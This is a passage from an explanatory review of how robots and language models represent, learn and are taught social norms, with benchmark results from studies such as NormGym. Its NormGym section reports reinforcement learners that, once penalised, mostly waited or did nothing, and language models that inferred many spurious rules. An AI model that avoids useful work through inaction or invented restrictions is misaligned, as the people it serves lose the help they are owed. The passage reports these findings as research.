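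The response times from that experiment suggest a way to organise the robot's memory. People took about 1.1 seconds to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene and 1.3 seconds to accept one from elsewhere, as if the picture had already brought the scene's own prescriptions to mind. Prohibitions showed no such advantage and took longer overall. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues propose that people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action. Murder is prohibited on a beach, for example, but people don't need to think of that when they arrive. A robot could likewise load the prescriptions when it enters a room and look up a prohibition only when it considers a particular action, which would also save much of the computation.

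For any of this to work, the robot has to recognise which context it is in. It could collect enough features to identify the context as a whole and then activate all the norms for it. Or it could let single features, such as a chair or someone else's phone, activate their own norms without identifying the context. The tests described later examine how well current models recognise contexts.

The robot can only estimate a norm's prevalence. Malle and colleagues want the designer to supply a starting value, which the robot then updates by watching people and asking them. The share of people who named a norm in the early research, which went as low as 21%, would be a poor starting value. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports that when people were asked whether such actions were permitted, 97%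 agreed on average, even though only a third of earlier participants had thought of some of them. A robot that started from 21% would therefore greatly underestimate how many people accept the norm.

To estimate how strongly people demand that a norm be followed, the robot has to combine evidence of how consistently they comply, how strongly they word their requests and warnings, and how severely they react to violations. When two norms conflict, the robot should violate the one that people insist on less, so it needs an estimate for each.

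The requirement for an organised set is the most speculative of the six. Malle and colleagues imagine a network with the most important or widely shared norms at its core. Each node would be an instruction with its demand, and each link would give the probability that two norms are active in the same context. If the robot noticed people whispering and returning books to a trolley, it could use the network to infer that it is probably in a library and retrieve the other library norms. People tend to mention widely shared norms first, which is some evidence for a core, but the correlation is weak (about 0.26 in size). Malle, Austerweil and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for a network.

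### Two ways of writing a norm

The most familiar way to write a norm in logic is as a conditional:

C → D(A)

Here C is the context, A is the action and D is a *deontic operator*, a symbol that marks the action as required, forbidden or permitted. "If the robot is at a bedroom door, it must knock" has this form.

The arrow causes problems because standard logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the robot must knock, and must apologise if it hasn't knocked. Once it has knocked, "if it hasn't knocked, it must apologise" is true because the first half is false. But so is "if it hasn't knocked, it must lock the door", which nobody wants as a norm. The arrow also keeps the same conclusion when further conditions are added. If being in the library implies that one must be quiet, then so does being in the library during a fire. Malle and colleagues mention only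 that the conditional has "unattractive properties", and refer to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm on duties that arise when someone has neglected another duty.

They prefer to write the norm as a relation between the action and the context:

D(A, C)

This can be read as "in context C, action A is required". The formula no longer becomes true merely because the robot is somewhere else, and the library during a fire can have its own norms. They also doubt that C is a checklist on which every item must hold. A library with no visible books is still a library, so they would have the robot estimate how likely the context is from the features it can see.

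Engineers still use the conditional. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn from rewards, combines it with a separate definition of a violation. An agent violates an obligation only if its knowledge base establishes that the condition holds and doesn't establish the required outcome. A robot that stands in the corridor without knocking therefore violates nothing. This handles the simplest cases, but only because the definitions added to the first formula do what the second formula would do.

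Neither formula has a place for who must act. If a carer may open the medicine cabinet but a resident may not, the designer has to put that difference into C. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, instead make the role part of the norm. In their format, "a goalkeeper must defend its goal" becomes *must* applied to a role, an action and an object: (goalkeeper, defend, own goal). Other qualifiers can relate two such statements, as in "the customer pays *before* the waiter serves the food". A separate mapping, called a grounding, links the roles and objects to particular people and things. Children in a meadow can ground the goalposts in two trees, and a team of robots can play under the same norms with real posts. Designers could reuse a norm about serving meals in a second care home in the same way, provided that both homes have that norm.

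Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, represent a norm as a record with named slots, called a norm frame. The slots are for the behaviour, the context, the evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and the prevalence, from "never" to "continuously". A frame needs a behaviour and at least one of evaluation and prevalence, so a robot can begin one after learning that people often sing at recitals and add the evaluation later. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses similar frames and stores each one under the person who stated the norm. When a woman called Karli tells the system "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", it stores the norm as hers only.

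### Whether one number is enough

Norms vary in strength, but the usual deontic operators can't express this variation. Malle and colleagues therefore let the deontic operator D take any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Values below 0.5 represent prohibitions and values above it prescriptions, with strength increasing with distance from 0.5. Knocking on a bathroom door might have a value of 0.95, greeting everyone in the corridor 0.6, and sitting in another resident's chair 0.2.

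People seem to think of norms as having degrees, since English speakers largely agree on how to rank terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle also had people rate such terms, and the ratings gave almost the same order as the rankings, with a correlation of 0.98. From the results he built a scale with five levels of prohibition, five of prescription, and permission in the middle. "Tolerated" came out as either a weak prohibition or a grudging permission, roughly as one would expect if the boundary between prohibition and permission is gradual.

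But each participant judged either the prohibitions or the prescriptions. The results therefore show that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon", but not that a prohibition at 0.1 is as strong as a prescription at 0.9. A robot that has to bring a resident her tablet at eight but mustn't wake her would need that information, because it has to compare a distance above 0.5 with a distance below it.

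The single number also fails when people disagree. Olson and Forbus give an example in which a robot receives five opinions about eating on the bus. The driver and a sign permit it, two friends say that one should not eat, and a stranger says that one should. On the scale from 0 to 1, these opinions are two values of 0.5, two of 0 and one of 1. Their average is 0.4, a very weak prohibition that none of the five expressed. Similarly, 0.5 could mean that everyone considers the action optional, or that half the community requires it and the other half forbids it. A robot would be fairly safe in the first community but could offend many people in the second.

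Other statements don't fit on the scale because they leave more than one possibility open. "You don't have to wear shoes" excludes a requirement, but shoes could still be optional or forbidden. The midpoint of those two is 0.25, which again looks like a mild prohibition. "Permitted" is also ambiguous. As Olson and Forbus point out, someone who asks "Can I eat here?" usually wants to know only that eating isn't forbidden, so a required action would also count as permitted. A driver who says "You can eat on the bus" means that eating is optional. The value 0.5 covers only the driver's meaning.

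Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to represent prevalence by the width of an interval around the demand value. This would at least distinguish a community that agrees from one that is split. But it can't represent the norm about signing the visitors' book, where the demand is high and perfectly certain, so the interval should be narrow, yet the prevalence is close to zero. Olson and Forbus's separate slots can represent such a norm. Their example is cheating, which most people condemn but which happens quite often.

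So one number can represent both the type and strength of a norm that the community agrees on, if someone first establishes that the two halves of the scale match. The robot needs a separate number to represent prevalence, and an average is not enough to represent disagreement.

### How sure the robot is

The robot may also be unsure whether the norm exists, especially in its first week. Several researchers represent this uncertainty with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining uncertain evidence. Each claim gets two numbers: *belief*, the share of the evidence that supports the claim, and *plausibility*, the share that doesn't contradict it. The gap between them is the share that neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

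Sarathy and colleagues attach such an interval to the deontic operator. In their library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], so the robot is nearly certain of it. A prohibition on talking has [0.3, 0.6], because some of the evidence supports it, some contradicts it and some is missing. The interval measures how certain the robot is that a norm exists, not how strict the norm is. A value of 0.3 on the demand scale would mean a mild prohibition, but even a very strict prohibition can have the interval [0.3, 0.6]. If the robot has no evidence about an action, it starts with [0, 1].

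Dempster-Shafer theory can represent ignorance in a way that ordinary probability can't. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, explains that if the evidence gives a one-third chance that somebody considers shoes obligatory, ordinary probability must assign the remaining two-thirds to the view that they are not obligatory, even if nothing supports that view. Dempster-Shafer theory can leave the two-thirds uncommitted. It also lets evidence support a set of answers, so a robot can treat "You don't have to wear shoes" as support for "optional or forbidden" without dividing that support between the two.

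Suppose the robot is learning whether people in the home must leave the chair by the window free for one resident. A carer says they must, and the robot gives her statement a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Another resident agrees, and the robot gives that statement a weight of 0.5, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. Together, the two statements leave 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 uncommitted, so the belief in the norm is 0.80. Nothing contradicts the norm yet, so its plausibility is 1.

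Then a visitor says that anyone may sit there, and the robot gives this a weight of 0.3. Dempster's rule, the theory's standard method of combination, multiplies each part of the old evidence by each part of the new:

| | Visitor: against the norm (0.3) | Visitor: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Carer and resident: for the norm (0.8) | 0.24, contradictory | 0.56, for |
| Carer and resident: uncommitted (0.2) | 0.06, against | 0.14, uncommitted |

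The rule discards the contradictory 0.24 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.76. That gives 0.74 for the norm, 0.08 against it and 0.18 uncommitted. The belief is 0.74 and the plausibility is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The visitor has lowered both numbers but also narrowed the interval between them from 0.20 to 0.18, because the robot now has more evidence.

Eventually the robot has to decide whether to act on the norm. Olson and Forbus's system accepts a claim once the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9. The midpoint here is 0.83, too low for the system to accept the norm yet. Olson admits that he chose the same threshold arbitrarily, and suggests that a lower one would make an agent more gullible and a higher one more sceptical. The robot might reasonably leave the chair empty on much weaker evidence, since doing so has almost no downside.

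The weights are harder to justify than the arithmetic. Olson proposes that a hearer should estimate how often it would express its own true opinion in the speaker's position. In his example, a barista shouts at a customer to put on shoes just after his boss has scolded him, and the demand gets a weight of only 0.3. People can imagine being that barista, but a robot without similar experience has much less to go on, so somebody would probably have to set the weights or work them out from each speaker's record.

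Dempster's rule also treats its sources as independent. If the resident was only repeating what the carer had told her, the belief of 0.80 is too high. Even entering the same statement twice would increase the robot's confidence. Olson modifies the rule to ignore evidence it has already counted. He also keeps the weight of every statement below 1, because a source with a weight of 1 would override every source that disagreed with it.

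A narrow interval can still hide a disagreement. For the bus, with a weight of 0.9 for each of the five opinions, Olson and Forbus's method gives about [0.47, 0.48] to both "optional" and "impermissible". The intervals are narrow because hardly any evidence is uncommitted, even though the community is evenly split. The two separate entries do show the split, which the average of 0.4 did not.

A narrow interval doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned the right norm. Sarathy and colleagues tested a different updating method, which takes a weighted average of the old belief and the belief supported by new evidence. They used people's answers about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom, and simulated two agents walking from one to the other. One agent always knew where it was, while the other was unsure near the boardroom door. Of the people asked, 42% said that talking was permitted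 in the library. The first agent ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for this norm, which contains that figure. The second agent counted some of the boardroom evidence as evidence about the library and ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but doesn't contain the figure. Each interval comes from a single simulated run, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but any robot that confuses its contexts could make the same mistake.

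### Norms the robot can state

All these formats are explicit, meaning the robot stores each norm as an item it can look up. A robot could instead learn only the behaviour. After enough training, it might steer round the chair by the window without having stored anything about whose chair it is.

Malle and colleagues object that such a robot couldn't express what it had learned. It would have learned only that going round the chair is the best thing to do, whether the reason was a norm, someone's habit or a wrinkle in the carpet. It also couldn't diagnose a conflict between norms, because it would have to represent both to notice the conflict. Suppose a resident feels faint and the chair by the window is the nearest seat. A well-trained robot might lead her straight to it. But if the chair's usual occupant complained, the robot couldn't explain which norm it had set aside or why.

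People don't have a complete list of their norms in mind either. In the picture experiments, they failed to mention many norms that they accepted immediately when asked about them. But a robot with only a trained behaviour couldn't answer such a question at all.

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 about systems that learned from rewards or from watching people. Their argument fits language models less well. A language model keeps no separate list of norms, since everything it has learned is spread across its numerical weights. Yet it can state a norm in words, describe how strongly people would insist on it, and point out that helping the faint resident conflicts with leaving the chair free. An agent can evidently learn without explicit representations and still be able to talk about norms.

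The norm that a model states may not be the one that guides its action. Olson distinguishes *explainability*, a system's ability to give people readable justifications, from *inspectability*, people's ability to examine its internal state and find out how it reached its output. Language models are very good at giving justifications but, so far, hard to inspect. A model whose choice changes with the wording, as in Libert and colleagues' tests, could presumably produce a sensible norm to justify either choice. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) identifies a related problem, that modal expressions such as "must" bias language models' normative judgments. A robot with this bias might treat a casual remark as a strict norm because of its phrasing.

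One remedy is to have a language model turn what people say into norm frames and have separate planning software check the robot's actions against them. The staff could then read the robot's norms, correct a wrong one, and delete the entry for the chair when the resident moves away. They couldn't do that with a norm that exists only in a model's weights. People can also edit a written list of norms in the model's instructions, but the model may still not follow a norm on the list.

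Even a strict check depends on perception. If the frame contains the right chair, the right resident and a demand of 0.9, the robot will still break the norm if it doesn't identify which chair is hers from its camera images.

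## Learning norms from behaviour and disapproval

A robot that can store norms still has to find out which ones apply where it works. People could tell it, as the next section describes, but Malle and colleagues point out that signs are rare and that people may put norms into words even more rarely. For most situations in the care home, the robot has to rely on unspoken evidence: how people behave, how their behaviour burdens them or benefits others, and whether anyone approves or disapproves.

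### What each kind of evidence reveals

Newcomers to a cafeteria look around to see whether people clear away their own dishes. Children readily infer norms from what others do from the age of two or three. If nearly everyone does something, that is some evidence of a prescription, and the observer can also roughly estimate how common the behaviour is. Behaviour reveals much less about prohibitions, because people who obey one usually do nothing visible. A robot could watch a common room for a month without seeing anyone open another resident's letters or juggle, and it could not tell from this that only the first is prohibited.

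Common behaviour may also reflect what people want, as with eating ice cream on the beach. Malle and colleagues suggest uniformity as a clue of a norm, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. The clue isn't very strong, because people also walk upright in much the same way as a result of their anatomy.

The consequences of behaviour are better evidence for telling norms from wants. Behaviour that burdens the person doing it, such as queuing, suggests a norm, as does behaviour that benefits someone else, such as tipping or holding a door open. If people rarely do something that visibly hurts others, such as taking ice cream out of their hands, there is probably a norm against it.

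Consequences can reveal a prohibition even when people obey it. If a resident who loves football sits next to the remote control while his neighbour watches a cookery programme, something is presumably stopping him from changing the channel. But the robot can only infer this if it has information about his love of football and the options open to him. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that no existing algorithm could use such information.

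Disapproval is the most direct evidence of a norm. When somebody scolds a queue-jumper, both the queue-jumper and the bystanders learn that he broke a norm, and shouting indicates a stronger demand than a raised eyebrow. Approval is much less useful, because people hardly ever praise compliance, such as standing in line or not cheating on a test. They mostly praise those who do more than a norm requires, so a robot that learned prescriptions from praise might mistake optional kindnesses, such as bringing care-home residents flowers, for duties and overlook actual duties, such as bringing them lunch.

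### Three doors and a rebuke

We can calculate how much these kinds of evidence differ in strength. Suppose the common room has three doors, and the robot sees three people leave by the left one. If a norm requires everyone to use the left door, and everyone obeys it, the probability that all three do so is 1. If people choose their doors at random, it is (1/3)³, or 1/27. What the robot saw is therefore 27 times as probable under the norm as under random choice. Statisticians call this number a *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds of one explanation against the other.

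But people rarely choose doors at random. Perhaps the left door is nearest to the lift, and each person has a 90% chance of using it for that reason alone. The probability of three departures by the left door is then 0.9³, or 0.73, even without a norm. A norm would make them only 1/0.73 ≈ 1.4 times more likely, so the robot has learned almost nothing about whether there is one.

A fourth person then leaves by the right door, and a carer tuts at him. This couldn't happen if everyone obeyed the norm, so suppose that 5% of people break it. The man's choice of door alone is slight evidence against the norm, since it has a probability of 5% if there is a norm and 10% if there is only a preference. The tut is much stronger evidence for the norm. If carers tut at half of all violations, and at one departing person in a hundred for unrelated reasons, the tut is 50 times more likely if there is a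 norm. The whole incident therefore favours the norm by 50 × 0.5 = 25 to 1.

With the same 5% of violations, each departure by the left door favours the norm by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06 to 1, so it would take about sixty to match the one incident. The figures for tutting are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if carers ignored nine violations in ten, the incident would still be as strong evidence as about thirty departures.

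The tut could mean that the man broke a norm requiring everyone to use the left door, or one forbidding only the right door. The earlier departures may favour the first possibility, because if the left and middle doors were both allowed and equally convenient, three people would all choose the left one only one time in eight.

### Working back from behaviour to rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead infers the rewards from people's behaviour, on the assumption that they are trying to get as much reward as possible. If carers regularly take the long way round the television, for example, it infers that walking in front of the screen has a negative reward.

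A program of this kind can learn what people do in each context, and perhaps how much it matters to them. But Malle and colleagues object that, without additions, it can't distinguish actions that benefit the person from those that benefit the community, so it would rate both queuing and eating ice cream as valuable. It also can't tell when a norm applies to some people and not to others, so after observing a classroom, it would classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking the norms.

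The program could also leave a norm out because it seems to serve no purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. According to ethnographers, much of this does not improve the arrows. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

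A system that treated a working arrow as the goal might well skip smoking the feathers, which would violate Awá norms. The best evidence that these are norms is that the others mock the one man who does things differently, making arrows 2.3 metres long with brightly coloured feathers.

Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake by assigning a reward to dark feathers. The system would then copy the arrows correctly, but it would still need the mockery to determine whether dark feathers were a norm or just the local taste.

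### Why there are so many arbitrary norms

The Awá's rules about feathers and smoke are "silly rules", because nobody's welfare depends on them directly. To find out why groups have such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members. Some members punish violations, and belonging to a group is worthwhile only if enough members do. Members don't know how many others punish, so they have to estimate it from the encounters they see.

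Silly rules provide extra encounters in which little is at stake. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members survived better after a false alarm about enforcement, because their members soon saw that others were still punishing. They also broke up faster when too few punishers really were left. But when signalling a willingness to punish was too burdensome, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

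If this account is right, a robot will meet many norms that it can't work out by asking who would get hurt. It will also see more enforcement than it would in a group with only important rules, and so have more to learn from.

### Learning from penalties

A robot could treat disapproval as a negative reward and learn by reinforcement to avoid whatever causes it. Disapproval is the strongest kind of evidence for a norm, but the robot has to commit or witness violations to get any. Malle and colleagues don't want robots to experiment on people by trial and error. A robot could practise in a simulated world instead, but they suspect that building such a world may be as hard as programming the norms directly. Disapproval is also rarest in communities where nearly everyone follows the norms, and those are the communities where one would want to train a robot.

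### Bayesian rule induction

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that applies something like the three-door calculation to a list of 68 possible norms. The learner initially assigns each norm a low probability. It enters a simulated world where agents get reward from eating apples. Each agent has its own plot, some have roles such as cleaner or farmer, and the apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from someone else's plot and another that requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

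At every step, it does the following for each candidate:

1. It predicts what the other agents would do if the norm existed, assuming that they want apples but try not to violate norms.
2. It compares this prediction with what they actually did.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule: P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm).

Walking around a neighbour's apples is odd for an agent that only wants apples but normal for one that also obeys a norm against taking them. The learner can therefore infer a prohibition from agents who are obeying it. To do this, it considers what the agent gives up by acting this way, which Malle and colleagues had said algorithms couldn't do. But the learner knows from the start that everyone likes apples, whereas the care robot would first have to find out who loves football.

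The learner also assumes that all the other agents know the same norms and mostly follow them, so it can pool the evidence from everyone without working out what each agent believes. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards need millions.

The learner did badly on a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. The learner took these failures as a sign that the norm did not exist, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4. In a care home where the carers are too busy to answer call bells promptly, it might similarly conclude that nobody has to.

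The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. When all five real norms were in force, it eventually accepted 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When only one real norm was in force, 6% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of these errors came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other errors arose because it judged each candidate norm separately, so evidence for one norm also counted as evidence for others that overlapped with it.

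These experiments included no sanctions, though Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they could be added. Sanctions would probably help with the farmers, since people don't scold someone for failing to do what nobody expects of him. The fixed list is another limitation, because the learner can never discover a norm that isn't on it. When three learners started with no experienced agents to watch, they still eventually agreed on norms, many of them silly. A group of robots that learned mainly from one another might do the same.

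### NormGym

Language models don't need a list of norms, since they can put any norm they come up with into words. In November 2026 Li and colleagues published NormGym, a simulated world that tests whether language models can work out an unfamiliar norm. Its 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't succeed by recalling ordinary manners, as it might in NormAct, a test covered later.

The model controls the newcomer, which shares a room with five to nine other agents. Each agent has two goals, usually to reach some place and then to leave, and at each step it can move one square or wait. Twelve of the norms restrict where agents may go, such as "every agent must leave through the left door". Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a bend to the left. The other eleven allocate shared things,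 for example by giving each shirt colour its own seating area. An agent can always break the norm, but when it does, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one step.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café, where at least one of the others ignores the norm so that there are violations to observe. At each step the model records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The tests use its final guess. For each norm there are three tests in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a room the model hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by accident. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

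| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new room | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (two networks) | 8.0–12.7% | 2.0% | 10.7–16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

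The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can follow nearly all of these norms once somebody states them, so most of its failures come from not having worked them out. The best models lost only a few points in a new room, which suggests that what they did learn was more general than a route through the café.

The difficulty of the norms varied by model. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.7% on the queues, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the allocation norms, with 48.5% against 30.3%.

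Li and colleagues report a human score of 88.0%, which counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a selection of 25, or about four attempts per norm. If each person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four people would master it 94% of the time. The score shows that people can solve the tasks, as the researchers intended, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

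The reinforcement learners were separate networks, each trained on a single norm for a million steps. They gained 10 points for each goal and lost 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision. Without the penalties, they completed almost every task in the café but usually broke the norm in the process. With the penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test runs they did nothing else. Waiting reliably avoids breaking most norms, but a care robot that only waits isn't much use. The networks were fairly simple, so a better method might achieve more with the same penalties.

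### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

The language models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models went on breaking norms and receiving penalties. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw others make 173 moves that broke this supposed norm, none of which received a red cross. It dropped this guess only when it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

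Compliance was weak evidence in the three-door example, but in NormGym every violation brings a red cross, so a single unpunished move within six squares should have been enough to refute the belief. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

Part of the difference may come from the prompts. They describe the newcomer's own penalties in words and include a record of earlier ones, but show another agent's penalty only as a cross in the current picture. A model given an equally good record of everyone's penalties might learn more from them.

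Like the Bayesian learner, the models also inferred norms that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were spurious. In one case it correctly inferred that the queue had to bend to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. A robot that followed rules like these might never offend anyone, but it would take some very strange routes.

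Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The model became much better at the training exercises. For example, its score for judging whether another agent's move broke a norm rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But in the full test, the best version reached a joint success rate of only 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), up from zero, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. A larger model might gain more, but nobody has reported trying it.

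NormGym is easier than a care home in several ways. It has one norm at a time, and that norm never changes. The other agents follow scripts, and the prompt states that a social norm may apply. The model receives everyone's position as text, so it doesn't have to recognise people from a camera image. Above all, the red cross is immediate and unmistakable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but no NormGym results for them seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the scores may understate what the best models can do.

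### Fainter signals

Three studies with text-only models come closer to the signals that people give. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) removed sanctions. It showed models a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and asked for the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern or norm, this rose to 81.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained even more. So strong models can learn a norm from compliant behaviour alone, but often do so only when the prompt suggests there may be one. The hint helped GPT-5.5 little or not at all and made Mistral Medium 3.1 worse. There were only 38 chats, and a Gemini model marked the replies, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

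*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests language models in group chats where the other members react to norm violations. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, retracted its remark or changed its manner within three turns 84.3% of the time, while the weakest of the six models did so 57.6% of the time. Across all the models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct complaint and 61.4% after mockery. These figures may overstate how well the models respond, because an apology counts as a repair whether or not the model has understood what it did wrong.

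Wynn and colleagues made the sanction as uninformative as possible. Two models discussed difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its message followed a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Otherwise they answered "No response." Newcomers that only remembered past conversations mostly failed to learn the norm. The researchers then added a component that tries to identify the norm and edits the newcomer's message to follow it. Messages followed the norm about 69% of the time when this component used Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model they tried in that role.

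But when the other models also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those along with the norm. In one case the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the learned rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". A robot that learned this way would likewise copy a carer's habit of humming when she knocks on doors.

Copying everything is sensible as long as it has no drawbacks, since the newcomer gets its answer either way. Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy fewer when doing so has a drawback. To see whether the models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. The models didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both norm-following and correct answers fell by more than half.

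GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to this kind of copying, though the check included only norms that the model had already mastered.

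Malle and colleagues recommend giving a robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for its role, because observation leaves out so much. The robot would then update these norms from what it sees and what people tell it. The care robot would know on its first day not to open the residents' letters, but would still have to learn about the chair by the window.

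## Teaching norms by instruction and correction

The robot will learn about the chair by the window most quickly if someone tells it. Teaching takes people's time, but a teacher can tell the robot what it would miss by observation, and can do so before it upsets anyone.

People can teach norms to a robot in three main ways. *Instruction* means stating the norm or telling the robot what to do, as in "Knock before you go in". In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the action, or guides the robot through it, so that the robot can copy it. *Evaluation* means judging what the robot has done or proposes to do, with a word such as "good" or with a score. People often combine these methods, as in "No, knock first", which is an evaluation followed by an instruction.

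### What each method conveys

An instruction can give the context, type and strength of a norm in a few words, as in "You must knock at bathroom doors". As Malle and colleagues point out, it can also convey prevalence ("Everybody here is making a donation"). But the teacher has to think of the norm first, and the picture experiments showed that people fail to mention many norms. Instructions also leave a lot out. "Keep the noise down" doesn't specify where or until when the norm applies, or whether there are exceptions, such as a fire alarm.

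A demonstration conveys details that are hard to put into words, such as how loudly to knock and how long to wait for an answer. It conveys much less about the norm's type and strength, because a carer who knocks to show the robot a norm looks just like one who knocks out of habit. Prohibitions are as hard to demonstrate as they are to learn by observation. Demonstration also takes the most work from the teacher, who has to carry out the task herself, perhaps in several rooms, before the robot can identify which features of the context matter.

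In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use expert demonstrations to work out which actions may be obligatory or permitted in a given situation. They then force the agent to take the obligatory ones, so it has much less to learn by trial and error. However, the agent may mistake some of the experts' habits for obligations.

Evaluation suits prohibitions and can be as short as one word, while a score can also show how serious a mistake was. But the robot has to do or propose something first, and a "no" gives it little information about what it should have done instead. If the robot could do eight things at a closed door, a "no" still leaves seven, whereas an instruction picks out one. The robot may not even know whether the teacher objected to its entering, its speed or the time of night.

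Teachers can also state a fact and let the robot infer how to act. An instruction such as "Go round that chair" covers only one movement. If the robot already has norms about people's belongings, telling it "That's Mrs Ellis's chair" also gives it a reason not to leave trays on the chair, and to stop treating it specially once Mrs Ellis has moved away.

### How people choose to teach

Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle at Brown have studied which teaching methods people choose. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* that, in Chi and Malle's initial studies, most people who trained an agent to act appropriately in a medical setting combined instruction with evaluation. In Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare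 setting. They could either instruct the robot or evaluate its proposed action, and 89.5% used both methods.

That figure means that few teachers stick to one method, but they may not use the two equally. They chose between them based on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done, and how well it had been learning overall. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that the choice also changes as the teacher's trust in the robot grows. A learning program that accepts only scores, or only instructions, therefore can't use some of the input that most teachers would naturally offer.

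Teaching becomes more work when the robot makes mistakes. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people spent more time teaching a robot when it made errors, and gave it more detailed feedback on particular parts of a movement. The errors could also change which form of feedback people chose. The extra teaching probably helps the robot, but care-home staff don't have much time for it.

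Two earlier studies had disagreed about how trust changes during teaching, so Chi and Malle then tested directly whether interactive teaching itself affects trust. The title of their 2024 paper indicates the result: *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. Their 2025 paper has a more qualified title, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*.

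It is reassuring that performance matters so much to trust, since a carer who trusted the robot only because she had taught it might stop checking it too soon.

### Learning from both kinds of feedback

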